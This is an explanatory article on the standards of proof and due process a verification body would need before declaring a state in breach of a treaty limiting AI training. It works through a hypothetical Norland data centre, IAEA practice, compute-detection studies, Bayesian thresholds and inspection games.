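# Due process and standards of evidence before declaring a state in breach of an AI treaty

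## What declaring a state in breach of an AI treaty involves

A treaty that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI) needs a procedure for deciding whether a member state has broken it. The people who decide will rarely have complete evidence, and the suspected state will control much of the evidence that exists.

In a hypothetical case, a country called Norland belongs to an AI treaty and runs a data centre with 4,000 specialised AI chips. Norland has told the treaty's inspectors where the site is and that the chips answer customers' questions using a model that existed before the treaty. The chips normally draw less power at night, when customers are asleep, but for six days in March the meter records a high, nearly constant load. The operator says it used the chips to work through a backlog of documents. A rival government says it has intelligence confirming that Norland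 was secretly training a new model, but it will not show that intelligence to anyone.

The treaty organisation can make two kinds of error. It makes a false accusation if it declares Norland in breach when Norland kept the treaty. The term also covers a false public charge of breach by another government. A missed violation occurs if Norland did train the model and the organisation either fails to discover it or discovers it but doesn't declare a breach.

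If Norland is falsely accused, it may lose chips and trade, and under some proposals it may face attack. Other members also have less reason to open their own sites once they see that keeping the rules doesn't protect them from punishment. The harm from a missed violation is harder to state. Norland keeps a model that the treaty forbids, and rivals who suspect this may start secret projects of their own. Any further harm depends on how dangerous such models are, and people disagree widely about that, so a dispute over a power record may really be a dispute over AI risk. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone will accept many false accusations to avoid one missed violation, while someone who expects a cheat to gain little more than a commercial lead will not.

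A body that accepts weaker proof will catch more states that cheat, but it will also condemn more honest ones. Demanding stronger proof has the opposite effect. Reducing both wrongful findings and missed violations requires better evidence.

### A draft treaty and its limits

An AI treaty here means an agreement between states that caps the training of AI systems and has an international verification body collect and assess evidence on whether members comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI proposes the agreement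 because it expects catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods (*Summary*, 2026).

Training a model adjusts its internal parameters through an enormous number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft uses this number as a stand-in for danger because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report in advance, open the code and data to review, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the limit is 10^23 FLOP.

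The ban starts at a level of training computation below that of models companies had already trained by 2025. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low as a buffer, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation. A single run slightly over the threshold might therefore do no direct harm, but they fear a programme of such runs that nobody detects.

Counting operations is practical only if someone knows where the chips are. The draft therefore requires states to keep any cluster with more than the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, in sites that they declare and inspectors can enter. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 such chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Norland's site has 250 times as many. Assuming that its chips match the H100 and run at the same efficiency,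 each performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, so that six days of training would come to

4,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 518,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or twice the banned amount. The site would cross the line in about three days. An organisation that takes months to reach a view would in this case be judging something long finished.

The draft gives two bodies responsibility for running its system. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, receives declarations, coordinates the monitoring of chips and compiles evidence. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, appoints the Director-General, approves inspections of suspected sites and determines whether a violation has occurred. The Council takes its own initiatives only by consensus, and either country can veto the Technical Body's actions. Both countries also run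 their own verification efforts, and the Technical Body must give them all the information it has.

No such treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one is missing. The closest thing to it is a dialogue between the United States and China, the two governments that the draft would put in charge. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They did set up a channel for AI incidents and a forum that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the forum would meet by November. Official statements from both capitals, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the forum's purpose as an exchange of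 views on risks and benefits.

On 17 November the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place around the summit. These announcements neither cap training nor create a body that could find either country in breach.

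### How the IAEA deals with non-compliance

Practical experience with findings of breach comes from arms control, mainly from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Scher and colleagues say they modeled their Executive Council on the IAEA's governing board.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and, as the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) explains, requires these states to accept IAEA checks. A safeguards agreement between each state and the IAEA sets out what the state must declare and what the agency may inspect. A state can break this agreement without being close to building a bomb, for instance by leaving nuclear material out of its declarations. Similarly, under an AI treaty, Norland could breach a duty to report a training run even if the run itself was harmless.

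The IAEA Statute gives inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need to account for the material under safeguards. Officials of the state may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. These rights apply only to the extent that they are relevant to the safeguards agreement with that state.

The inspectors belong to the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, led by a Director General. The Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, the assembly of all member states. The Statute forbids the staff to take instructions from outside the agency, but it places the Director General under the Board's authority. The staff are therefore independent of individual governments, but not of governments acting together.

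The Board consists of 35 states. The outgoing Board designates some of them for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. Each state has one vote, and the Board decides most questions, including findings of non-compliance, by a simple majority of those present and voting. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, two governments decide by consensus.

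Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who transmits the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the non-compliance within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the agency can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These penalties are modest, and the report to the Security Council matters most because the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

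Nearly every step in that article uses the word "shall", so on paper the process is close to automatic. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* makes this point, but adds that the process works this way "in theory". *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* lists the Board's formal finding as a separate step, after the Director General has passed on the report. At that step governments turn a technical report into a decision, and a duty to report a breach has little force until someone agrees that a breach exists. VCDNP counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to 2022, so there are few precedents to learn from.

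### Proof, and the stages of a case

A finding of non-compliance, or breach, is a formal decision by the competent body that a state has broken its obligations. An inspector's suspicion does not count as a finding, and neither does a speech by a rival's foreign minister, even a damaging one.

The standard of proof is how sure the deciding body must be before it makes a finding. Suppose the body has heard all the evidence about Norland and thinks it 70 percent likely that secret training took place. It must declare a breach if the standard is "more likely than not", but on the same evidence it must not declare one if the standard is 95 percent.

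The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence stays unclear. Suppose the operator's job logs for the six days are missing, and nobody can establish whether a disk failed or someone wiped it. The charge fails if the accuser bears the burden, but if Norland bears it, Norland has to show that the chips did lawful work, which it may be unable to do without the logs.

Neither the IAEA Statute nor the MIRI draft specifies how sure the deciding body must be. Article XII.C of the Statute refers to non-compliance that the Board "finds", and the draft refers to a violation that the Council "determines". The draft hints at who bears the burden of proof, since a state must switch off its chips if the technical body cannot get sufficient assurance about how a site uses them. That doubt does not by itself make the state a violator.

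A case can pass through five stages: warning sign, clarification, assessment, finding and response. It can end at any of them. The warning sign may be a tip from an insider or a foreign government, or it may be an anomaly, which is an unusual observation that needs an explanation because it might result from a violation. In Norland's case, the warning signs are a flat power record and a hostile accusation. During clarification, Norland must explain the matter within a time limit, which the MIRI draft sets in days. Norland gives its account of the documents and hands over whatever logs it has.

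During assessment, technical staff test that explanation. They can compare the logs with the meter, rerun some of the declared work to see whether it draws as much power, or visit the site. They then write an account of the facts, including what they could not establish. Suppose they conclude that the backlog explains four of the six days, and that the chips probably ran training on the other two.

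The finding must also identify which obligation the facts violate. Two days of training at full rate would come to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If Norland was building a new model, that is below the ban threshold but well inside the monitored band, and the breach is a failure to report the run and obtain approval. If it was retraining its old model, the run was prohibited, because it used about seven times the 10^23 FLOP ceiling for such work. The power meter reading would be the same in both cases. A body that announces only that Norland "violated the treaty" omits which breach occurred, which is what other governments most need to know.

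On paper, the response is the last stage. The MIRI draft allows the Council to impose extra monitoring, require the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, its term for measures that range from sabotage and seizure to military force. But the draft also lets a member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", without waiting for a finding. A response can also come long after a finding. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026), and the resolution sending that finding to the Security Council came almost fifteen months later (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

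## What evidence an AI verification body would have

Norland's case began with a power record and an accusation. Inspectors with access to the site could collect a good deal more evidence, although much of the equipment they would want does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what a full verification system could look like.

One proposed plan resembles a financial audit. Each state declares all of its large-scale AI computing, and the verification body checks that the declarations are true and complete. To test whether they are true, it confirms that models and outputs were produced as the state says and have the properties the treaty requires. To test whether they are complete, it accounts for all use of the known data centres and looks for undeclared chips. Inspectors therefore need to find computing that no declaration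 covers, rather than recognise forbidden training when they see it.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do. Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips. Sensors such as power meters could measure the chips from outside, while a separate computer repeats some of the declared work. The other three layers depend on people, and are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the intelligence agencies of member states. Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. The human layers need little preparation, but the technical ones need much more research, and until that is done Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could probably get round them.

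"Large-scale" here means thousands of chips running for several months. The MIRI draft regulates clusters of more than 16 chips, and Norland could have crossed its training limit in three days. A system that works at large scale may well fail for clusters that small or runs that short.

### Finding and counting the chips

A chip register lists every AI chip, its owner and its location. A register is practical for new chips because few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from a handful of factories to a declared site.

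Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, but it used public sources and looked only for large buildings, so inspectors with treaty rights should do better.

A violation would appear in the register as chips that left the factory and never arrived at a declared site, or as a hall with 3,900 chips where the register lists 4,000. But the same discrepancies could arise innocently, because owners scrap burnt-out chips or sell them on, and clerks enter a serial number twice. No international register exists, so nobody knows how often such errors would occur. Even if only one entry in a thousand were wrong, some 20,000 chips worldwide would be in question, enough for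 more than 1,200 clusters of 16 if all of them matched the H100.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. In the low-technology version, which could start immediately, inspectors would count the chips in each hall and install cameras to show that none leaves. In a more advanced version, the time each chip takes to respond to servers around the world would show roughly where it is. This requires a secret key inside the chip that nobody can extract, and current chips are probably not secure enough.

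Cameras may record a technician carrying a chip out of the hall, but the footage can't establish whether the chip had failed or where it went next. Inspectors also can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, whether in person or on camera.

Satellites help mainly with large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and say the method might fail below it. "Reliable" here is a judgement rather than a measured detection rate. At the same ratio, Norland's site would draw about 4 megawatts, which is below that limit. Cooling equipment best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, but a data centre full of ordinary computers needs it too. An image may therefore justify a visit, but it doesn't show what type of chip is in the building or what work the chips do.

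### Power meters and chip counters

Training a model differs physically from using it to answer questions. A chip produces an answer by running data forward through the model. In training, it also runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updates the model's parameters. When many chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle.

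Four studies tested how well such patterns identify training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power meter of a whole data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip and probe but fitted the detector only to recordings of declared work, so that it flags anything that looks different. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chip's own counters, such as those for power, temperature and memory use.

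| Study | Test conditions | Training detected | Permitted work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues, site meter | Simulated five-minute records; operator hides nothing | At least 96% | 1% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | 930 five-second recordings from one chip; models new to the detector | 97% of all recordings sorted correctly | Counted in the same 97% |
| Kimpson, current probe | 23.4 hours on one chip, with one small model | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | 0.6% while writing answers, 0.1% while idle |
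| Rahman and Tajdari, chip counters | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.9% | 3.06% |

These are good results for a young field, but they come from laboratories and simulations. Two of the studies used an H200 hosted by the same company, and none measured a working data centre with thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's figures also hold only if the operator can't tamper with the counters, and preventing that would require security hardware that current chips lack. Detection is weaker when someone disguises the training in a way that is new to the detector. The detection rate fell to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case and to between 48 and 88 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's, though an additional test brought the latter back to at least 98 percent.

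Small false-alarm rates add up at a large site. If a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent held at Norland, about 120 of its 4,000 chips would look like training chips at any moment while doing permitted work. A 1 percent rate for the site meter means roughly three flagged windows a day at a compliant facility. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that pools a day's readings before raising an alarm, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

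Detection also depends on how often the meter takes a reading. In the same simulations, a meter that took one reading a second, rather than at least two, detected only a third of the training runs. Norland's flat six-day record might come from a meter too slow to register the pulse. In that case, the verification body could tell from the record that the chips were busy, but not what they were doing.

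A training-like rhythm can also have innocent causes. Kimpson and colleagues mention non-AI programs that repeat a cycle, the chip's power management, and large batches of AI work processed offline. Norland's backlog of documents would be such a batch. Kimpson and colleagues did not measure how often these batches set off the detector, so the 1 percent rate, which comes from simulated everyday traffic, is not enough to determine whether the operator is telling the truth.

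False-alarm rates also don't carry over reliably from one laboratory to another. Kimpson ran two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings. One mislabelled every recording of a chip processing prompts as training, while the other made this mistake in 2.4 percent of cases. Both were trained on the same basic set of recordings, and a user could not have known in advance which would fail. A treaty body would have to measure a detector's error rate at each site before relying on its alarms there.

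Kimpson's own detector avoids part of this problem because it compares the chip with its own declared work. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of such work. However, the chip spent only about half an hour of that time answering prompts. The detector raised no alarms during that half-hour, but a test that short is compatible with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour. The detector also depends on complete reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, as a careless inspector might, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. In another check, using a reference recorded in a single session, the detector flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

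An alarm from this detector means that the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. Ordinary scientific computing set the detector off almost continuously. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards.

Heat offers similar information, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. But none of the four studies tested an external heat sensor, and there is no comparable error rate for one.

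### Repeating the declared work

A meter gives indirect evidence about a computation. The verification body can check more directly by rerunning some of the operator's declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust and comparing the results. If the operator declared false jobs to hide other work, some results will not match, or the claimed job will need far less computing than the operator said.

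Honest results do not match perfectly either. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them. That order varies with the type of chip, the software and how busy the machine is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through the same software, produced 80 different answers.

Karvonen and colleagues' own method reduces this noise. Language models choose each token (a word or word fragment) partly at random, and the method makes the operator and the checker use the same random numbers. More than 98 percent of tokens then agree. The researchers could tell a compressed copy of a model from the full one almost perfectly after 300 tokens, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1 percent. They tested three models on two types of chip. For the largest model, small changes in the settings were hard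 to separate from harmless differences between chips.

With that model, one honest software package also differed from the reference about as much as a real fault did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest baseline. Better statistics can't remove this difficulty. A treaty body would likewise have to decide which chips and programs count as acceptable before it tests anyone, because its false-alarm rate depends on that list.

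These results concern models that answer prompts, and training is harder to repeat. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest training runs that start from different random numbers end with different parameters, and that both are valid, so a verifier has no single correct result to compare. A verifier can repeat short stretches of training, up to rounding errors, if the operator has committed to a saved starting point and to the order of the data. An operator who lost those files can't pass this test, whatever the reason for the loss.

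Reruns cover only a sample of the declared jobs. If 1 percent of declared jobs are false, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one false job, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. Even if every rerun matches, the results show only that the declared jobs took place. The chips could also have run undeclared jobs.

Network records could narrow that gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a device compute and time-stamp a short digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. On request, the operator would show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. A violation would leave traffic that fits no declared job, but so might a backup, a software update or a badly kept log. The check also needs a computer that neither side can use to steal the other's models, and Scher and Thiergart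 consider such shared facilities hard to achieve.

### What staff can reveal

Large projects need many people, and some of them may talk. A whistleblower can supply information that meters don't record, such as the purpose of a run, the name of a secret site, or a copy of an instruction. Interviews can expose contradictions between colleagues. Scher and Thiergart think both methods are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the interviewees lie.

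Neither view rests on measurements from an AI treaty, since no such programme has ever run. Testimony can suggest a breach even when the state has complied. An employee may hold a grudge, repeat a rumour or misunderstand a project after seeing a small part of it. Two engineers may contradict each other because one has forgotten a date. A technician at Norland might honestly report "training" after watching a permitted test. An employee's silence also proves little, especially where speaking to inspectors is dangerous.

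### Four kinds of breach

The value of this evidence depends on the alleged breach. Refusal of access is the easiest to prove, because both sides can record when and why inspectors with a valid mandate were kept out. The dispute will be about whether the mandate covered that room, or whether a fire or a military secret excused the delay. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make non-cooperation a violation in itself, and that inspectors could also presume it to indicate a deeper violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The first approach requires only proof of the refusal, while the second also requires an inference that will sometimes be wrong, since a state may refuse access to protect trade secrets.

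Undeclared chips are hard to find, but once inspectors find them, their existence is fairly easy to prove. Inspectors can photograph the chips, read their serial numbers and test them. If the treaty requires a state to declare every cluster above a certain size, it doesn't matter what the chips were calculating. A late form or an unreported sale may explain the omission and make it less serious, but the chips were still undeclared. Missing chips are much weaker evidence, because a hundred absent serial numbers do not prove that a hidden site exists.

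A finding of training above the limit requires proof that the chips were used for training and that the amount of training exceeded the limit. The detectors described above address the first point, but they can have trouble distinguishing training from running a model. Processing a long prompt uses a chip's full capacity, much as training does, which probably explains why one detector confused the two. Kimpson also recorded training runs that calculated every update and then discarded it. The detector flagged these just as it flagged real training, although the model never changed. If a treaty defines training as changing a model's parameters, the detector's signal can't establish that training took place.

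Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their site meter would also detect small, lawful training runs. Inspectors need to know a run's size to tell whether it is lawful, and they cannot determine that from the rhythm of the power supply. The strongest proof would probably combine the operator's logs and saved files with a successful rerun of part of the training.

A ban on research produces the most ambiguous evidence. The MIRI draft restricts work on more efficient training methods, among other subjects. Such work can consist of a conversation, some mathematics and an experiment on fewer than 16 chips, none of which would appear in a register or on a power meter. The remaining evidence is notes, code, testimony and patterns of employment. Of the eight treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the two from MIRI include monitoring where AI researchers work.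 A dozen specialists who stop publishing and leave their jobs may have joined a secret project or a company that keeps its work private.

Even complete records may not settle whether a research project breaches the treaty. A technique that lets a chip multiply numbers faster makes training cheaper, but it also makes a lawful chatbot cheaper to run. Two experts could read the same code, agree on all the facts and still disagree on whether the treaty forbids it. No error rate exists for such judgements, and measuring one would probably require agreement on the right answers first.

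### What an unexplained gap proves

The accounting approach reduces many of these questions to one about chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator would argue that it had complied. It would report everything its chips did, provide confirmation that the report is true, and show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

At the rate assumed earlier, Norland's 4,000 chips could perform about 10^25 operations in March. The MIRI draft sets its reporting threshold at 10^22 operations (0.1 percent of that total), its ceiling for retraining at 10^23 (1 percent) and its ban at 10^24 (10 percent). The account would therefore have to be almost perfect to exclude every kind of breach. But a site can easily lose 1 percent of the month, about seven and a half hours, to a crashed job, a cooling fault or a missing log file.

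Power readings alone can't close an account this tightly, because arithmetic has no fixed energy price. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy per operation on one A100 chip varied almost 25-fold with the number format and the data. They then calculated how much undeclared computing a perfect power record could fail to exclude, even for an inspector who had confirmed the format of the declared work. The answer lay between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. (It can exceed one because some kinds of operation run faster than the declared kind.)

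With several further checks and assumptions, the upper figure fell to 0.059. One of those checks is an independent reading of the chip's clock speed, which no inspector can take today. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their result to whole data centres. If it did hold for Norland, the remaining 5.9 percent would be about 6 × 10^23 operations over the month, six times the ceiling for retraining an old model.

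A gap in a state's chip-hour records proves that the account is incomplete. If the treaty requires complete records, that may be a breach, though a minor one. The gap also sets an upper limit on any hidden work, since chips can't do more than their capacity in the missing hours. This limit can clear a state. For example, if inspectors have independently confirmed all but 0.05 percent of Norland's chip-hours in March, those chips did not carry out an unreported run above 10^22 FLOP that month. A gap large enough for a forbidden run shows only that one was possible, because the chips may have stood idle, run weather forecasts or done lawful work that nobody recorded.

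If reruns confirm Norland's backlog for four of the six days and no records survive for the other two, 192,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, enough for a serious violation. Inspectors might have grounds to ask for the chips to be switched off while they investigate. To say that the chips were probably training during those two days, they would need more evidence, such as a one-second pulse on a fast meter, a saved copy of a new model, or testimony from an engineer who was there.

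## Calculating how likely a violation is

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sites. (The best laboratory detectors of AI training do somewhat better.) If only 1 site in 100 breaks the rules, a flagged site is about 16 percent likely to be in violation, not 95 percent.

Suppose inspectors use a detector to test 10,000 sites, 100 of which are in violation. The detector flags 95 of those 100. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 compliant sites, which is 495. So 95 of the 590 flagged sites, or about 16 percent, are in violation.

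### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, does the same calculation in one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a violation are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there is none. The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the new evidence. They come from the base rate, which is how common violations are, and here they are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none. For a flag from this detector, it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 19 to 99, so the probability of a violation is 19 / (19 + 99), or about 16 percent.

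A second flag from an independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 19 again, making them 361 to 99, or a probability of about 78 percent. A third makes them 6,859 to 99, or about 99 percent. Several independent tests can therefore provide strong evidence of a violation even when one test alone does not.

But the tests have to be independent, meaning that whatever misled the first is no more likely than usual to mislead the second. Running the same detector twice on Norland's chips wouldn't count as two independent tests, because a backlog of documents that looked like training on Monday will probably look like training on Tuesday. A foreign intelligence report wouldn't be independent either if its author had seen the same power record. Suppose that, once the first flag is known, the second signal is only twice as likely if Norland cheated as if it didn't. Its likelihood ratio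 is then 2, the odds are 38 to 99, and the probability of a violation is about 28 percent. An analyst who overlooked the shared source would have put it at 78 percent. Some of the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war lacked independence in this way.

### How high the probability must be

Whether 28 or 78 percent is enough for a finding of breach depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability of a violation, C_F the cost of a false accusation and C_M the cost of a missed violation. If the deciding body declares a breach, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it declares nothing, its expected cost is p × C_M. Declaring a breach is the cheaper course when

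p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F, or equivalently p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If missing a violation and making a false accusation are equally harmful, the threshold for finding a violation is a 50 percent probability. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false accusation, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. A single flag would then justify a finding, even though about five in six of the sites found in violation this way would be compliant.

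The threshold rises steeply if an accusation may trigger an attack. Suppose the harm from a miss is still 9 and the ordinary harm from a false accusation is still 1, but one accusation in five leads to an attack, and the harm from attacking an innocent state is 100. The expected harm from a false accusation is now 1 + 20 = 21, and the threshold is 21 / (21 + 9), or 70 percent. Two flags would still be enough if they were independent, but not if they shared a source.

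This calculation treats a correct accusation as harmless, which is doubtful when war is possible, because an attack on a guilty state also kills people. If a correct accusation does harm C_T, the body should compare C_F with C_M − C_T, the net harm it avoids by catching the violation. If an accusation has a one-in-five chance of leading to an attack, and an attack does 100 units of harm, C_T is 20, which is more than the 9 units from a missed violation. In that case no amount of proof would justify the accusation. Reducing the chance that a finding leads to an attack would help, but better detectors would not.

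The same rule gives a much lower threshold for milder steps. If a needless request for an explanation does 0.1 units of harm to an honest state, and failing to ask when there is a violation does 9 units of harm, the body should ask whenever the probability of a violation exceeds about 1 percent.

People who disagree about AI risk will put very different numbers into the formula. Someone who thinks a missed violation is 999 times as bad as a false accusation gets a threshold of 0.1 percent. That is below the base rate in the example, so anyone applying the rule would find every site in violation before testing it. A defender of the rule can reply that C_F was too low because it left out the harm of honest states quitting the treaty. But C_F then depends on a forecast of how governments will behave.

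### Inputs that nobody has measured

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the test, as the same detector shows under three different assumptions:

| Sites in violation | After one flag | After two independent flags | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 98% | 99.9% |

The base rate of violations for an AI treaty would be a guess, since there is no compliance record to count. The nuclear record helps little. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) examines eight cases since 1991, including South Korea and Egypt, while a later count by VCDNP found only six, so the total depends on what one counts as a case. Findlay also regards each case as unique, which makes it hard to treat any of them as representative of future cases.

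Such counts also leave out violations that nobody found. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme alongside the declared nuclear activities that the IAEA inspected, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts. Anyone estimating a base rate in 1990 would have counted Iraq as compliant.

Likelihood ratios are open to dispute too. Suppose one analyst thinks 90 percent of secret training runs would produce a power record like Norland's, but only 3 percent of lawful sites would. Her likelihood ratio is 30. A colleague who has seen many document backlogs puts the figures at 60 and 30 percent, for a ratio of 2. Starting from the same base rate of 1 in 100, she calculates a 23 percent chance of a violation and he calculates 2 percent. Both calculations are correct, and a laboratory error rate won't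 settle the dispute if it doesn't hold at Norland's site.

A body that reports a single probability hides this disagreement. It could instead report the range produced by all defensible inputs. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the disagreement does not affect the decision. But with two independent flags and the base rates in the table, the range runs from 27 to 98 percent, so a threshold of 70 percent falls inside it.

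### Inspection games

Using Bayes' rule with a fixed base rate treats violations like faults in a factory. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection from quality control because a state that cheats, unlike a faulty part, chooses when and how to do it. The base rate of violations therefore depends partly on the inspections.

An inspection game models this situation mathematically, with an inspector and an inspected party who each choose their best action given what the other may do. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the field to arms-control studies of the 1960s. Their model extends an ordinary statistical test by adding an inspected party who can manipulate the data to conceal a violation.

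*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) works through the simple case of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger gains nothing on average from dodging the fare if the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, checking one passenger in 20 is enough.

Arms control adds the possibility of a false alarm. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector's test has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β. The state gains d if it cheats undetected, loses b if it is caught, and loses f if it complies but suffers a false alarm. It does better to comply when

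−fα > −b(1 − β) + dβ, or equivalently β < (b − fα) / (b + d).

Suppose the state gains 90 from undetected cheating, loses 10 if it is caught, and loses 2 from a false alarm. To deter it, the miss rate must be below a limit of just under 10 percent. The detector from the worked example has a 5 percent miss rate, so it would deter this state.

Deterrence can still fail if the inspector is free to stop checking. When the state always complies, checks produce only false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop, which gives the state a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the two sides settle into a pattern where the state sometimes cheats. If the inspector loses 1 from a false alarm and 9 more from a missed violation than from a detected one, his formula gives a cheating rate of 1 in 172 for the same detector. After a flag, the odds of a violation are 19 to 171, a probability of 10 percent.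 With those losses, this is exactly the threshold at which the inspector does equally well by acting on the alarm or dismissing it.

Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspector to commit to checking every time and to announce the false-alarm rate in advance, in a way that the state believes. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The inspector picks the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state still has no reason to cheat. If the detector's measurement errors follow a bell curve, raising the alarm threshold until only 1 percent of honest sites set it off would increase the miss rate from 5 to about 17 percent, and the state would gain by cheating. The best rate for the inspector under the same assumption is about 2.2 percent. A body that promised a lower rate, perhaps to appear fair, would give the state a reason to cheat.

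If an inspection policy works, the state complies and every alarm is false. An inspector applying Bayes' rule would then ignore alarms, but the policy works only because the inspector follows them up. These false alarms are acceptable if they lead to a visit and some questions, but not if they lead straight to a finding of breach, because every state found in breach would be one that had complied.

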